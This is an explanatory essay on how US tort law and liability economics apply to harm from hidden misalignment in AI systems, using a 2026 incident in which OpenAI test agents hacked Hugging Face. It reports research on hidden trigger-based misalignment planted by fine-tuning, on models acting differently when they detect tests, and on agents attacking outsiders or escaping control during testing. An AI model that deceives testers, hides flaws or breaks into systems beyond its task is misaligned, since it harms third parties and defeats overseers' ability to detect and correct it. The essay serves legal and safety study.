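# Tort liability for harm from hidden misalignment in AI systems

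## Hidden misalignment and the basics of tort law

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. It covers companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), just as it covers careless drivers and surgeons. An AI developer trains a model, a large mathematical function that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer or a command to a computer. The model's behavior comes from training rather than from code written line by line, and it can include tendencies that the developer did not want and has not found. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. When nobody outside the company can see the flaw, the strength of that reason depends on what such flaws are like and on what an injured person has to prove.

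### What latent misalignment is

An AI system has hidden misalignment if it is disposed to act against what its developer or users intend, and ordinary testing and use do not reveal this disposition before it causes harm. Other problems with AI look similar from the outside. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes misuse, mistakes and misalignment by where the fault lies. In misuse, a person instructs the system to do harm, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. In a mistake, the system causes harm without any information that it is doing so, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because nothing told it that the line needed maintenance. In misalignment, the system "knowingly" causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving confident answers that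 get past human checkers although it has the information that they are wrong. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include even an instinctive bias left over from training.

A misaligned model also differs from one that fails because a task, such as writing a working program, is too hard for it. The misaligned model could do the task as its user meant it, but does something else.

The word "latent" also excludes misalignment that a developer would notice quickly, such as a model insulting every customer. Shah and colleagues argue that testing works well against mistakes because standard safety engineering already keeps severe accidents from human error very rare. Hidden dispositions are harder to test for, and recent experiments show why.

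### How a flaw gets past the tests

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, deliberately produced a hidden flaw in a model. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model (giving it a second, smaller round of training) on code full of security holes makes it misbehave far beyond coding, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. An obvious remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones, so the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. They then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, a hundred times each. Fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned.

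Next they asked the same questions but added an instruction to write the answer inside a coding template. The share of misaligned answers rose to 22.3%. With GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, it was 31.2%.

The cue need not look technical. In another run, the training data consisted of recipes that were harmless, except that every fish dish contained a poison. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but gave none to a user bored on a road trip.

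Further training did not fully fix the problem either. The researchers took a model trained only on the insecure code and fine-tuned it again on 10,000 examples of good conduct. It then appeared aligned on the standard questions, but with the coding template, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. A 0.41% rate is small, but it would mean about 4,100 misaligned answers per million prompts that used the template.

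Dubiński and colleagues call their setting a toy one. They planted the bad data, so they knew which cue to try. A developer that does not know which of its training examples were bad would be unlikely to guess the cue. Some evidence comes from more realistic training. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose results Dubiński and colleagues report, studied models that had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success. Later safety training eliminated misbehavior on chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools.

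A gap between talk and action also turned up in a commercial model. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the cybersecurity test it was taking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the episode in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute. On long tasks, a model has to work from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. A tester who only asked questions would not have found that the model still attacked in every run with all 16 additions in place. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK",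 it still attacked in 3 runs out of 25.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and the newer Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models may be better aligned, but they also recognized far more often that they were in a test of alignment, and the researchers could not say which change explained the lower rates. Their evidence covers only simulated cybersecurity tasks, and much of it rests on the models' own written reasoning.

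*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows formally that, under explicit assumptions about what models can do and what testers can observe, a finite number of tests cannot single out an aligned model if a model can behave differently when it detects a test. Good results show only that the model belongs to a class whose members all behave well under the test conditions. Tests still have some value, since a model that fails them is certainly not aligned. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) lists possible explanations for the same well-behaved answer, including a stable grasp of the value in question, a habit triggered by signs of a test, and a deceptive strategy.

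### Why the market pays little for it

Suppose two developers sell similar models, and one has spent an extra $10 million finding and removing hidden flaws. Both models pass the buyer's usual tests. In the recipe experiment, the tainted model even matched the original on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthful answers. The buyer has no reason to pay the careful developer more, and the careless one can make the same assurances for free. Alignment that customers can see does earn money, since they drop a model that ignores their instructions, but the $10 million was spent on flaws they can't see.

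Better tests would not wholly solve this, because the buyer is often not the person who gets hurt. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that when a company sells a product that may injure somebody outside the sale, the price does not reflect that risk. Economists call such a cost an externality, and one way to bring it back to the seller is to make whoever caused the harm pay for it.

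### The four parts of a tort claim

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of the US Congress, lists three purposes of tort law: to compensate people for wrongful injuries, to deter harmful conduct and to punish it. US tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case, so the answer to a new question can differ between states.

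The most common tort is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. A variation on this case shows what a plaintiff (the person who sues) has to prove. A frozen-food wholesaler uses an AI sales agent and tells it to raise sales. The agent breaks into the control system of a rival's cold store and switches off the refrigeration, spoiling $50,000 worth of stock. The developer of the underlying model had tested it and seen no such behavior. The rival sues the developer.

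The rival must first show that the developer owed a duty of care. This is fairly easy, because everyone owes reasonable care to people whose bodies or property their activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty does not depend on a contract, and the rival had none with the developer.

The next element is breach, the failure to take reasonable care. The rival might argue that the developer tested the model only in short conversations and never on the kind of long tasks it would perform for customers. This argument is much stronger if other developers routinely test their models on long tasks, because courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence.

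Causation has two parts. The rival must show that the stock would not have spoiled without the breach, and proving that the developer's model switched off the refrigeration is not enough to show this. The link between the breach and the harm must also be close enough for a court to recognize it, which usually means that the developer could have anticipated harm of this sort.

Last, a claim needs all four parts, and the fourth is damage of a kind that courts compensate. Spoiled fish qualifies because it is damage to property. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that if an AI sales agent malfunctioned and defrauded a customer, the customer would have no claim against the developer under existing negligence law, however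 careless the developer had been.

### Other routes, and what the plaintiff can recover

Under strict liability, defendants must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbor whose pet tiger injures someone and a person whose dynamite blast injures someone with flying rubble. The rule applies to abnormally dangerous activities, which remain highly risky despite reasonable care. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts look at the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. If a court put the release of a powerful AI model in this group, the cold-store owner would no longer have to prove breach, but would still have to prove causation and damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts seldom add activities to this group.

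Under products liability, a special set of rules for defective goods, the plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold a product that was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused the injury. The defect may be in the design, manufacture or warnings. Lawyers often call this liability strict, though van der Merwe and colleagues call it a mix, with some parts that work much like negligence. In the cold store example, the rival would argue that a model with a hidden tendency to sabotage competitors was defective when the developer sold it.

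The law is unsettled on whether software counts as a product. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and scholars disagree about whether it should stay the main one.

A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to restore the plaintiff's position before the injury. For the cold store, that is $50,000. Compensation for bodily injury can also cover pain and suffering. Courts may add punitive damages to punish or deter, but they reserve these for especially bad conduct. Weil says in the AXRP interview that current law requires the plaintiff to show malice or recklessness. The US Constitution also limits the size of punitive damages relative to compensatory damages. A developer that tested in good faith and missed the flaw would not ordinarily owe punitive damages.

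### Who may be sued

The rival cannot sue the model, which is not a legal person, but it can sue the developer that trained the model, the deployer that built the sales agent on it and offered the agent to customers, or the user, here the wholesaler. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing law already divides responsibility among these parties well enough, with manufacturers liable for defects and users for their own careless use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expresses more doubt, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice when many companies contributed to the system.

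In most US states, according to Weil, a plaintiff may collect full damages from any one of the parties liable for the same injury, and that party can then recover shares from the others. In the other states, each party pays only its own share. When misalignment is hidden, the user and the deployer can often defend themselves on the grounds that they took reasonable care and could not have known about it, which leaves the developer as the likeliest target. A California statute cited by Ramakrishnan bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense, so a developer there cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

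### Damages afterwards and rules beforehand

The liability discussed so far is ex post, meaning that the duty to pay arises only after harm has occurred. Ex ante regulation sets rules that developers must follow whether or not harm occurs. For example, a legislature could require developers to test models on long tasks before release or to get a license, and could penalize those that didn't comply even if they caused no harm. California and New York already require developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report incidents.

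Tort liability and regulation can work together. Courts treat the breach of a safety rule as powerful evidence of negligence, but complying with the rule does not usually protect a developer from suit. Regulators have to decide in advance which precautions matter, whereas liability leaves that to the companies, which have most of the expertise. Weil considers this the main advantage of liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues would still choose regulation if they could have only one, because some harms are too large or too hard to trace for lawsuits to deal with.

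Liability is also slow. Several years can pass between filing a claim and a final judgment, and most viable claims settle before then. The developer in the cold-store case would have had to decide how much testing to pay for long before any jury decided how much was reasonable.

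## How the prospect of damages could pay for a precaution nobody can see

The developer in the cold-store case had to weigh the cost of testing now against damages it might owe years later. In economists' simple model of this choice, a company that expects to pay for a large enough share of the harm can have good reason to pay for a precaution that no buyer or regulator will ever see.

### Adding up two costs

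A developer that spends nothing on alignment leaves a high risk of harm, but one that spends without limit eventually pays millions to remove a trace of risk. The best amount is in between, where the combined cost of accidents and prevention is lowest.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi treated reducing this sum as the main purpose of accident law. Geistfeld (2014) traces the analysis to a 1961 article by Calabresi. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, recalls that until then scholars saw how best to compensate victims as the only economic question about accidents. Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that the law could also change how people behave before an accident.

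Judge Learned Hand (1947) had already put a version of the idea into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 a barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor and hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had been away since the evening before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. It sank with its cargo of flour. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this rule, now called the Hand formula, an owner who skips a precaution is liable if B < PL, meaning the precaution would have cost less than the injury multiplied by its probability. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held that someone should have been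 aboard during working hours in daylight, so the barge's owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

### The model in symbols

The Hand formula helps a court decide whether skipping one particular precaution was careless. A developer has to decide how much to spend in total. Let x be its spending on alignment, p(x) the chance that its model causes a harm, and H the size of that harm in dollars. The chance falls as x rises, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Society does best when the developer chooses the x that minimizes

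x + p(x)H

At that point, one more dollar of spending would reduce the expected harm by exactly one dollar.

If the developer never has to pay for harm to others, it minimizes only x, so it spends nothing beyond what its customers can see and will pay for. If it must pay for all the harm, its costs are the same as society's, and it chooses the same x that society would. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, credits a 1973 paper by Brown with the first proof of this.

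In practice the developer expects to pay only some share of the harm, s, so it minimizes

x + p(x)·s·H

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives an earlier version of this formula. It multiplies the harm by the chance that the victim sues and caps the payment at the injurer's assets. Whenever a suit is less than certain, or the harm exceeds the assets, the injurer takes less care than is socially optimal.

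The figures in his numerical example fit an accident probability of e^(−0.1x), where x is the dollars spent on care, so every $10 of care cuts the risk by about 63%. For an accident that would do $100,000 of harm, the best level of spending is about $92, which leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident. An injurer with $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued expects to pay $30,000 for the same accident, or 30% of the harm, and spends about $80. Spending drops by only 13%, but the chance of an accident more than triples, to 1 in 3,000. With a curve of this shape, halving the share of the harm that the injurer expects to pay doubles the remaining risk.

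### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a developer is considering a $40 million program to search its new model for hidden flaws and train them out. The program would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%, reducing expected harm from $200 million to $100 million. After subtracting the program's cost, society would be $60 million better off in expectation.

The developer saves only s times $100 million, so it pays for the program only if s is above 40%.

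| Share of the harm the developer expects to pay (s) | Expected damages avoided | Gain or loss on the program |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 million | +$60 million |
| 60% | $60 million | +$20 million |
| 40% | $40 million | 0 |
| 20% | $20 million | −$20 million |
| 5% | $5 million | −$35 million |

The threshold for s is the cost of the precaution divided by the expected harm it prevents. If a $4 million test achieved the same reduction, the developer would buy it at any s above 4%. Weak liability can therefore still lead developers to buy cheap precautions, but not expensive ones. Searching for hidden flaws may well be expensive, because the developer does not know what it is looking for.

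### Why s is usually well below 100%

The developer pays only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to that developer's model, proves a claim in court and collects the money. Each step depends on the one before, so s is the product of all four. Suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody notices the harm, an 80% chance that they can then trace it, and a 60% chance that they then win. Winners collect 90% of the harm on average, since some developers cannot pay in full. Each of these numbers is at least 60%, but s is only 39%, and the developer in the example turns the program down. If the chance of winning rose from 60% to 65%, s would be 42% and the developer would go ahead.

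According to Shavell's 1983 paper, a victim may never sue because the harm is hard to trace to its source, appears only after a long time, or is spread so widely that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. His 2005 survey gives an example in which a victim has lost $100 but would have to spend $200 to sue, and so does not sue. The injurer knows this and skips a $1 precaution that would have cut the chance of the accident from 100% to 1%.

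Under this formula, a developer can lower its expected damages by reducing either p(x) or s. Suppose that s starts at 60%. The alignment program would then save the developer $60 million in damages. Making harm harder to trace, so that s fell to 30%, would save it the same amount without preventing any harm.

### Who has to see the precaution

In the example, no outsider has to know the program exists. The developer compares the $40 million with its own expected damages, and those damages depend on whether harm occurs.

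Buyers don't need to see the precaution either. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) describes diners who cannot tell which restaurant kitchens are clean. Like the developer that spent an extra $10 million on flaws its customers can't see, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals. But if restaurants must compensate every diner they poison, each one has a reason to keep its kitchen clean, whatever its customers believe. Shavell limits this to harms that money can compensate, because a diner who underestimates a risk of death still takes a bigger risk than he would want. The analogy to AI is closest when the injured person is a customer, but the developer has the same incentive when the victim is a stranger.

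Like the diners, the regulator in Shavell's 1983 model lacks information. It cannot see how much harm each company might do, so it has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Liability avoids this problem because each company acts on what it knows about itself. In his example, the potential harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. Liability alone does better than the best uniform standard when injurers have $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of being sued, but worse when they have $60,000 and a 50% chance. Using both together is usually best.

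A court applying strict liability needs to know only the amount of harm, but under negligence it must also judge the precaution, which is harder when the precaution leaves no visible trace.

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability is the most direct remedy for the externality, which he considers the core problem with advanced AI. He contrasts AI with climate change. Economists can estimate the damage from an extra ton of carbon dioxide, so a government can tax it, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular ton. He expects that it would be very hard to put a price in advance on an AI laboratory's decision to skip some testing, but that people will often be able to trace the harm to a particular system and its developer. If he is wrong about tracing, s falls and liability loses much of its advantage.

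Weil also argues that strict liability would push developers to look for new safety methods, whereas a regulator can only require methods that already exist. This matters for hidden misalignment because nobody yet has a reliable method for a regulator to require.

### What the developer has to believe

The developer itself does need a rough idea of how much the program would reduce the chance of harm. Suppose the program would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, but the developer believes it would only cut it to 1.8%. The developer then expects to avoid at most $20 million in damages, so it would not spend $40 million on the program even if it were certain to pay for all the harm. With s at 60%, it would spend the money only if it believed the program cut the risk by at least two-thirds of a percentage point.

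Shavell's 1983 paper includes a version of the model in which companies misjudge how much harm an accident would do. A company that underestimates the harm takes less care than it would under weak liability alone, while one that overestimates it takes more, which can offset the weakness. Misjudging the probability of an accident has the same effects. If the regulator knows something about the risk that the companies do not, it can correct their mistake with a minimum standard. This looks less promising for hidden misalignment, since developers generally understand their own models better than regulators do.

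Developers can still badly misjudge the risk. The GPT-4o model that misbehaved mainly inside a coding template looked almost harmless on ordinary questions. A developer that had tested it only on those questions might have put the risk near zero, and the prospect of damages would then have given it little reason to take precautions.

Liability gives a developer that is unsure whether a program works a reason to find out. Suppose the developer expects to pay for all the harm and thinks the program is equally likely to cut the risk by a full percentage point or do nothing. If it buys the program without knowing, it gains $10 million on average. If a study could first show whether the program works, the developer would buy it only if it does, and would gain $30 million on average. The study is therefore worth up to $20 million, assuming its results can't be used against the developer. But Ramakrishnan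 argues that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating their risks.

The developer also has to believe in s. Weil points out that the expectation of liability shapes a company's decisions, and that courts may take too long to settle the rules, so he would have legislatures set them in advance. A developer that wrongly thinks it will never lose in court will behave as if s were zero, and a large verdict ten years later comes too late to change what it spent on precaution.

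Some developers may also be reckless, or so sure of their own models that they ignore estimates of the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise this as an objection to relying on lawsuits. Weil agrees that the concern is serious and suggests compulsory insurance, so that a more cautious insurer would help estimate the risk.

### Evidence that people respond

The model assumes that people who expect to pay for accidents take more care. Posner writes that a small but growing body of research supports this, and that liability for negligence reduces accidents, including car accidents, partly through its effect on insurance premiums. Shavell is less sure about cars, because drivers may be careful mainly for fear of injury or criminal charges, in which case the threat of a lawsuit adds little. An AI developer's executives will rarely be physically at risk from their own model, so liability could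 matter more to them than to drivers. But evidence about drivers is a weak guide to how a company will budget for a flaw it has never seen.

### Damages that arrive late

Companies usually value a future dollar less than a dollar today. Suppose the developer discounts the future at 10% a year and would pay damages eight years after it spends the money on alignment. Each $100 of damages is then worth about $47 to the developer when it decides whether to spend. With s at 60%, the program saves the developer about $28 million in today's money, so the developer rejects it. Even with s at 100%, the program saves only about $47 million, which barely covers the cost.

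This is only partly a failure of liability, because society may also give less weight to a harm that is years away. The distortion comes from any delay between the harm and the payment, which interest on the award could offset, and from companies that discount the future more steeply than society would. Executives who expect to leave before any judgment may discount more steeply still. A long delay before the harm appears can also lower s, since it makes a lawsuit less likely.

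### Competition between developers

The $40 million in the example covers only the program itself. If the program also delays the model's release by a month, the developer may lose customers to a rival. Ramakrishnan describes AI companies as spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build new systems at "breakneck speed", so a month could be expensive. If the delay cost the developer $150 million in profit, the program would cost $190 million in total and save at most $100 million in damages. The developer would then skip it even if it expected to pay for every dollar of harm.

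The rival would earn much of that $150 million, so that part is not a loss to society. The program may be worthwhile for society even if it loses the developer money. If both companies ran such a program, neither would lose ground to the other, but neither can count on the other to run one.

The prospect of damages also gives a developer too little reason to fund alignment research, which Weil notes is a public good because other developers can use the results. If the program found a way to remove hidden flaws from every company's models, the developer paying for it would count only the damages it avoided itself. Weil proposes funding such research with prizes and subsidies. To slow an AI race, he suggests an antitrust exemption so that developers can coordinate, and agreements between countries.

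## Noticing the harm, tracing it and having a claim

The cold-store owner knew that its stock had spoiled, could find out whose agent was responsible, and had suffered a loss that courts compensate. Victims of a hidden flaw may have none of these advantages. In 2026, agents that AI developers were testing entered outside organizations' computer systems, and the aftermath shows how claims can fail before anyone argues about fault.

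### Who noticed and who traced it

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI dates the start of the main attack to July 8 and its peak to July 11–13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and announced it on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried it out, but they could not tell which model the system used. It might have been a commercial model with broken safeguards or a model that anyone could download.

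At first, OpenAI did not know either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face had noticed the harm within days, but only OpenAI could trace it to its source.

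Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that an OpenAI agent had also entered an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion in September and apologized for it on September 29, according to an Indian Express article first published by The New York Times.

| Step | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
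| Intrusion | July 8–13, by OpenAI's account | June |
| Discovery | By July 16, by Hugging Face | No date in either press account |
| Attribution | July 20, by OpenAI | By OpenAI, with no date in either account |
| Public disclosure | July 16, by Hugging Face, without a culprit; July 21, by OpenAI | September, by OpenAI |

Neither account of the Australian case mentions that the government had noticed the intrusion before OpenAI disclosed it.

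Outsiders can sometimes trace a model without the developer's help. In May, RubyGems, a registry where programmers publish software packages, had to pause new signups after an attack involving hundreds of packages. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that independent researchers later tied the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some of the package names contained the letters "oai". Without those names, the researchers would have had less evidence. OpenAI says it is investigating.

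OpenAI has since notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activities. Some of those parties may have learned about an intrusion only from that notice.

Break-ins are also among the easier harms to notice, because companies employ people to look for them. Suppose instead that a company's AI purchasing agent has a hidden tendency to favor one supplier. The company would pay slightly more and might never suspect the model.

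### Who holds the records

OpenAI could identify the intruders because they had run on its systems and left records there. It gave about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, to METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations. From these and other data, the researchers identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages and 700 that had joined the attack. Hugging Face's log showed what the intruder did on the company's servers, but not what the agents had written to each other beforehand.

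A plaintiff can demand such records in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened at OpenAI. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial. Discovery helps a victim much less if they don't yet know whom to sue, and it cannot produce logs that the developer has already deleted. Fifteen states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident.

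When the developer holds the only useful records, the chance of tracing a harm depends on how well it monitors its models and whether it admits what it finds. OpenAI did both in this case, though a week late. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not analyzed it first. If OpenAI had found the same evidence and said nothing, Hugging Face would probably have had a police report but no identified attacker.

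### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run it on their own computers. The developer gets no record of what the model does there.

After the attack, Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack log with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. Hugging Face wrote that one benefit was that no attacker data left its environment. Because the model ran there, Z.ai would have had no logs to search if GLM-5.2 had misbehaved during the analysis.

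If an open-weight model had carried out the July attack, no developer could have checked its records and come forward. The person running the model might have had logs, but would also have had a reason to delete them.

Even if Hugging Face had identified the model, the developer could have replied that somebody else had changed it. That could well be true, because anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can plant a hidden flaw by fine-tuning it. Dubiński and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant such a flaw in GPT-4o. Legal experts quoted by The Indian Express think liability is less clear for models that other people can alter, and Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports the same view from a discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus in October.

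In the earlier calculation, the developer's expected share of the harm, s, was 39% with an 80% chance of tracing the harm. If that chance is only 20%, s falls to about 10%, and the developer would pay only for precautions that cost less than a tenth of the harm they prevent.

Open weights do make it easier for a plaintiff to look for the flaw. Once the victim knows which model was involved, its experts can run and examine the model without asking anyone's permission. OpenAI, by contrast, has deactivated and encrypted the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), so an outside expert could examine it only with OpenAI's cooperation or a court order.

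### What the victims lost

The agents got into a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and obtained several credentials that its services used. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, or with the software it distributes. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. Its notice gives no figure for these costs.

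The damage was limited partly because the agents destroyed little. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later report, told Forlini that the agent had sent every destructive command to the cloud systems as a simulation, so none was carried out. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets, not looking for anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's loss was therefore mostly the cost of investigating and cleaning up.

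OpenAI's agents also got into four accounts on four other services. Press coverage of the Australian intrusion mentions no financial loss. Dickinson Wright cites reports of more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website, and those scans may have cost the UN nothing.

### Who has gone to court

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI and has indicated that it will not take legal action. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The company had commercial reasons not to sue, because OpenAI is one of its customers and, after the attack, gave Hugging Face access to OpenAI's most advanced models without the usual safety filters. A victim that does business with the developer may prefer a private arrangement to a lawsuit, which lowers s even when everyone knows who caused the harm.

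The plaintiffs in the lawsuits reported up to mid-November were states, a federal agency and a nonprofit. None was an organization whose systems the agents had entered.

| Who acted | When | Legal ground | Position by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida attorney general | Sued in June; asked for an emergency order on September 28 | State law on deceptive and unfair trade practices | No ruling reported |
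| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | Sued on September 29 | California's unfair competition law, relying on the state's anti-hacking law | OpenAI is contesting the suit |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigation became public on September 30 | Possible harm to consumers | Investigation open |
| California attorney general | Announced a subpoena on October 1; sued on November 16 | State laws, over unsafe testing and misleading statements | Newly filed |

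The Florida case began in June, when Attorney General James Uthmeier filed a complaint that accused OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT and blamed the product for suicides and for helping mass shooters. His September request for an emergency order added the agents' intrusions, as Sutton (2026) reports in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*. He filed the request with a state court in Highlands County, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). He wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models unless a third party has approved its safeguards. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, from late October, mentions the request but no decision.

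LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it. It claims it was harmed by having to divert staff and money to explaining the incident to regulators and the public, as The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST has to persuade the court that this spending gives it a right to sue over a break-in at another company, which looks like the weakest part of its case.

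Rob Bonta, the California attorney general, has more evidence. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI knowingly tested experimental models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI replies that he is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also told Myrow that it had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

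Public enforcers can act when victims are unwilling to sue or have lost too little to make suing worthwhile. But they are mainly asking courts to change how OpenAI works, and the cost of obeying such an order does not depend on how much harm the agents did. Ho expects that a judge could, for example, order OpenAI to improve its monitoring. That would be closer to regulation than to damages, but it would come after the harm and bind only one company. Other developers might still take more care if they expected similar orders. The FTC's investigation covers the whole industry, but Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

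### Why negligence law does not cover most of these losses

If Hugging Face changed its mind and sued for negligence, it would face a rule, more than a century old, that a company generally has no duty to take care to avoid causing others purely financial losses. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, such as when the two sides have a contract or the defendant invited the plaintiff to rely on its work.

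Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with two well-known cases. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock's workers carelessly dropped a steamboat's propeller. The US Supreme Court held that the dry dock owed nothing to the plaintiff, who had a contract with the boat's owner but did not own the boat. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an inaccurate audit report. A lender relied on it, lost money and could not recover from the accountants for negligence. Courts worry that one careless act can cause financial losses to a huge number of people, making liability unpredictable and possibly unlimited.

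The rule does not stop a plaintiff, such as the cold-store owner, from recovering financial losses that follow from damage to its own property. But suppose the sales agent had broken into the rival's computers, copied its price list and left the refrigeration running, and the rival had then spent $50,000 on forensic experts and new security. The developer's mistake and the size of the loss would be the same, but the agent would have damaged no property, so the rival would probably have no negligence claim.

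Californian law has a similar gap for unwanted access to computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee sent thousands of its staff a series of emails criticizing the company. Intel sued him for trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with somebody's movable property. The state's Supreme Court ruled against Intel because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. The time Intel's staff spent reading the messages and trying to block them did not count as harm to the computers.

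Hugging Face would have a better argument than Intel had. Intel's former employee did not break through any security, while OpenAI's agents stole credentials, ran code on Hugging Face's servers and forced it to rebuild machines. A court might decide that this impaired the servers. But trespass to chattels is an intentional tort, so Hugging Face would also have to show that OpenAI meant to interfere with its computers, and OpenAI did not know its agents had done so until a week after the attack ended.

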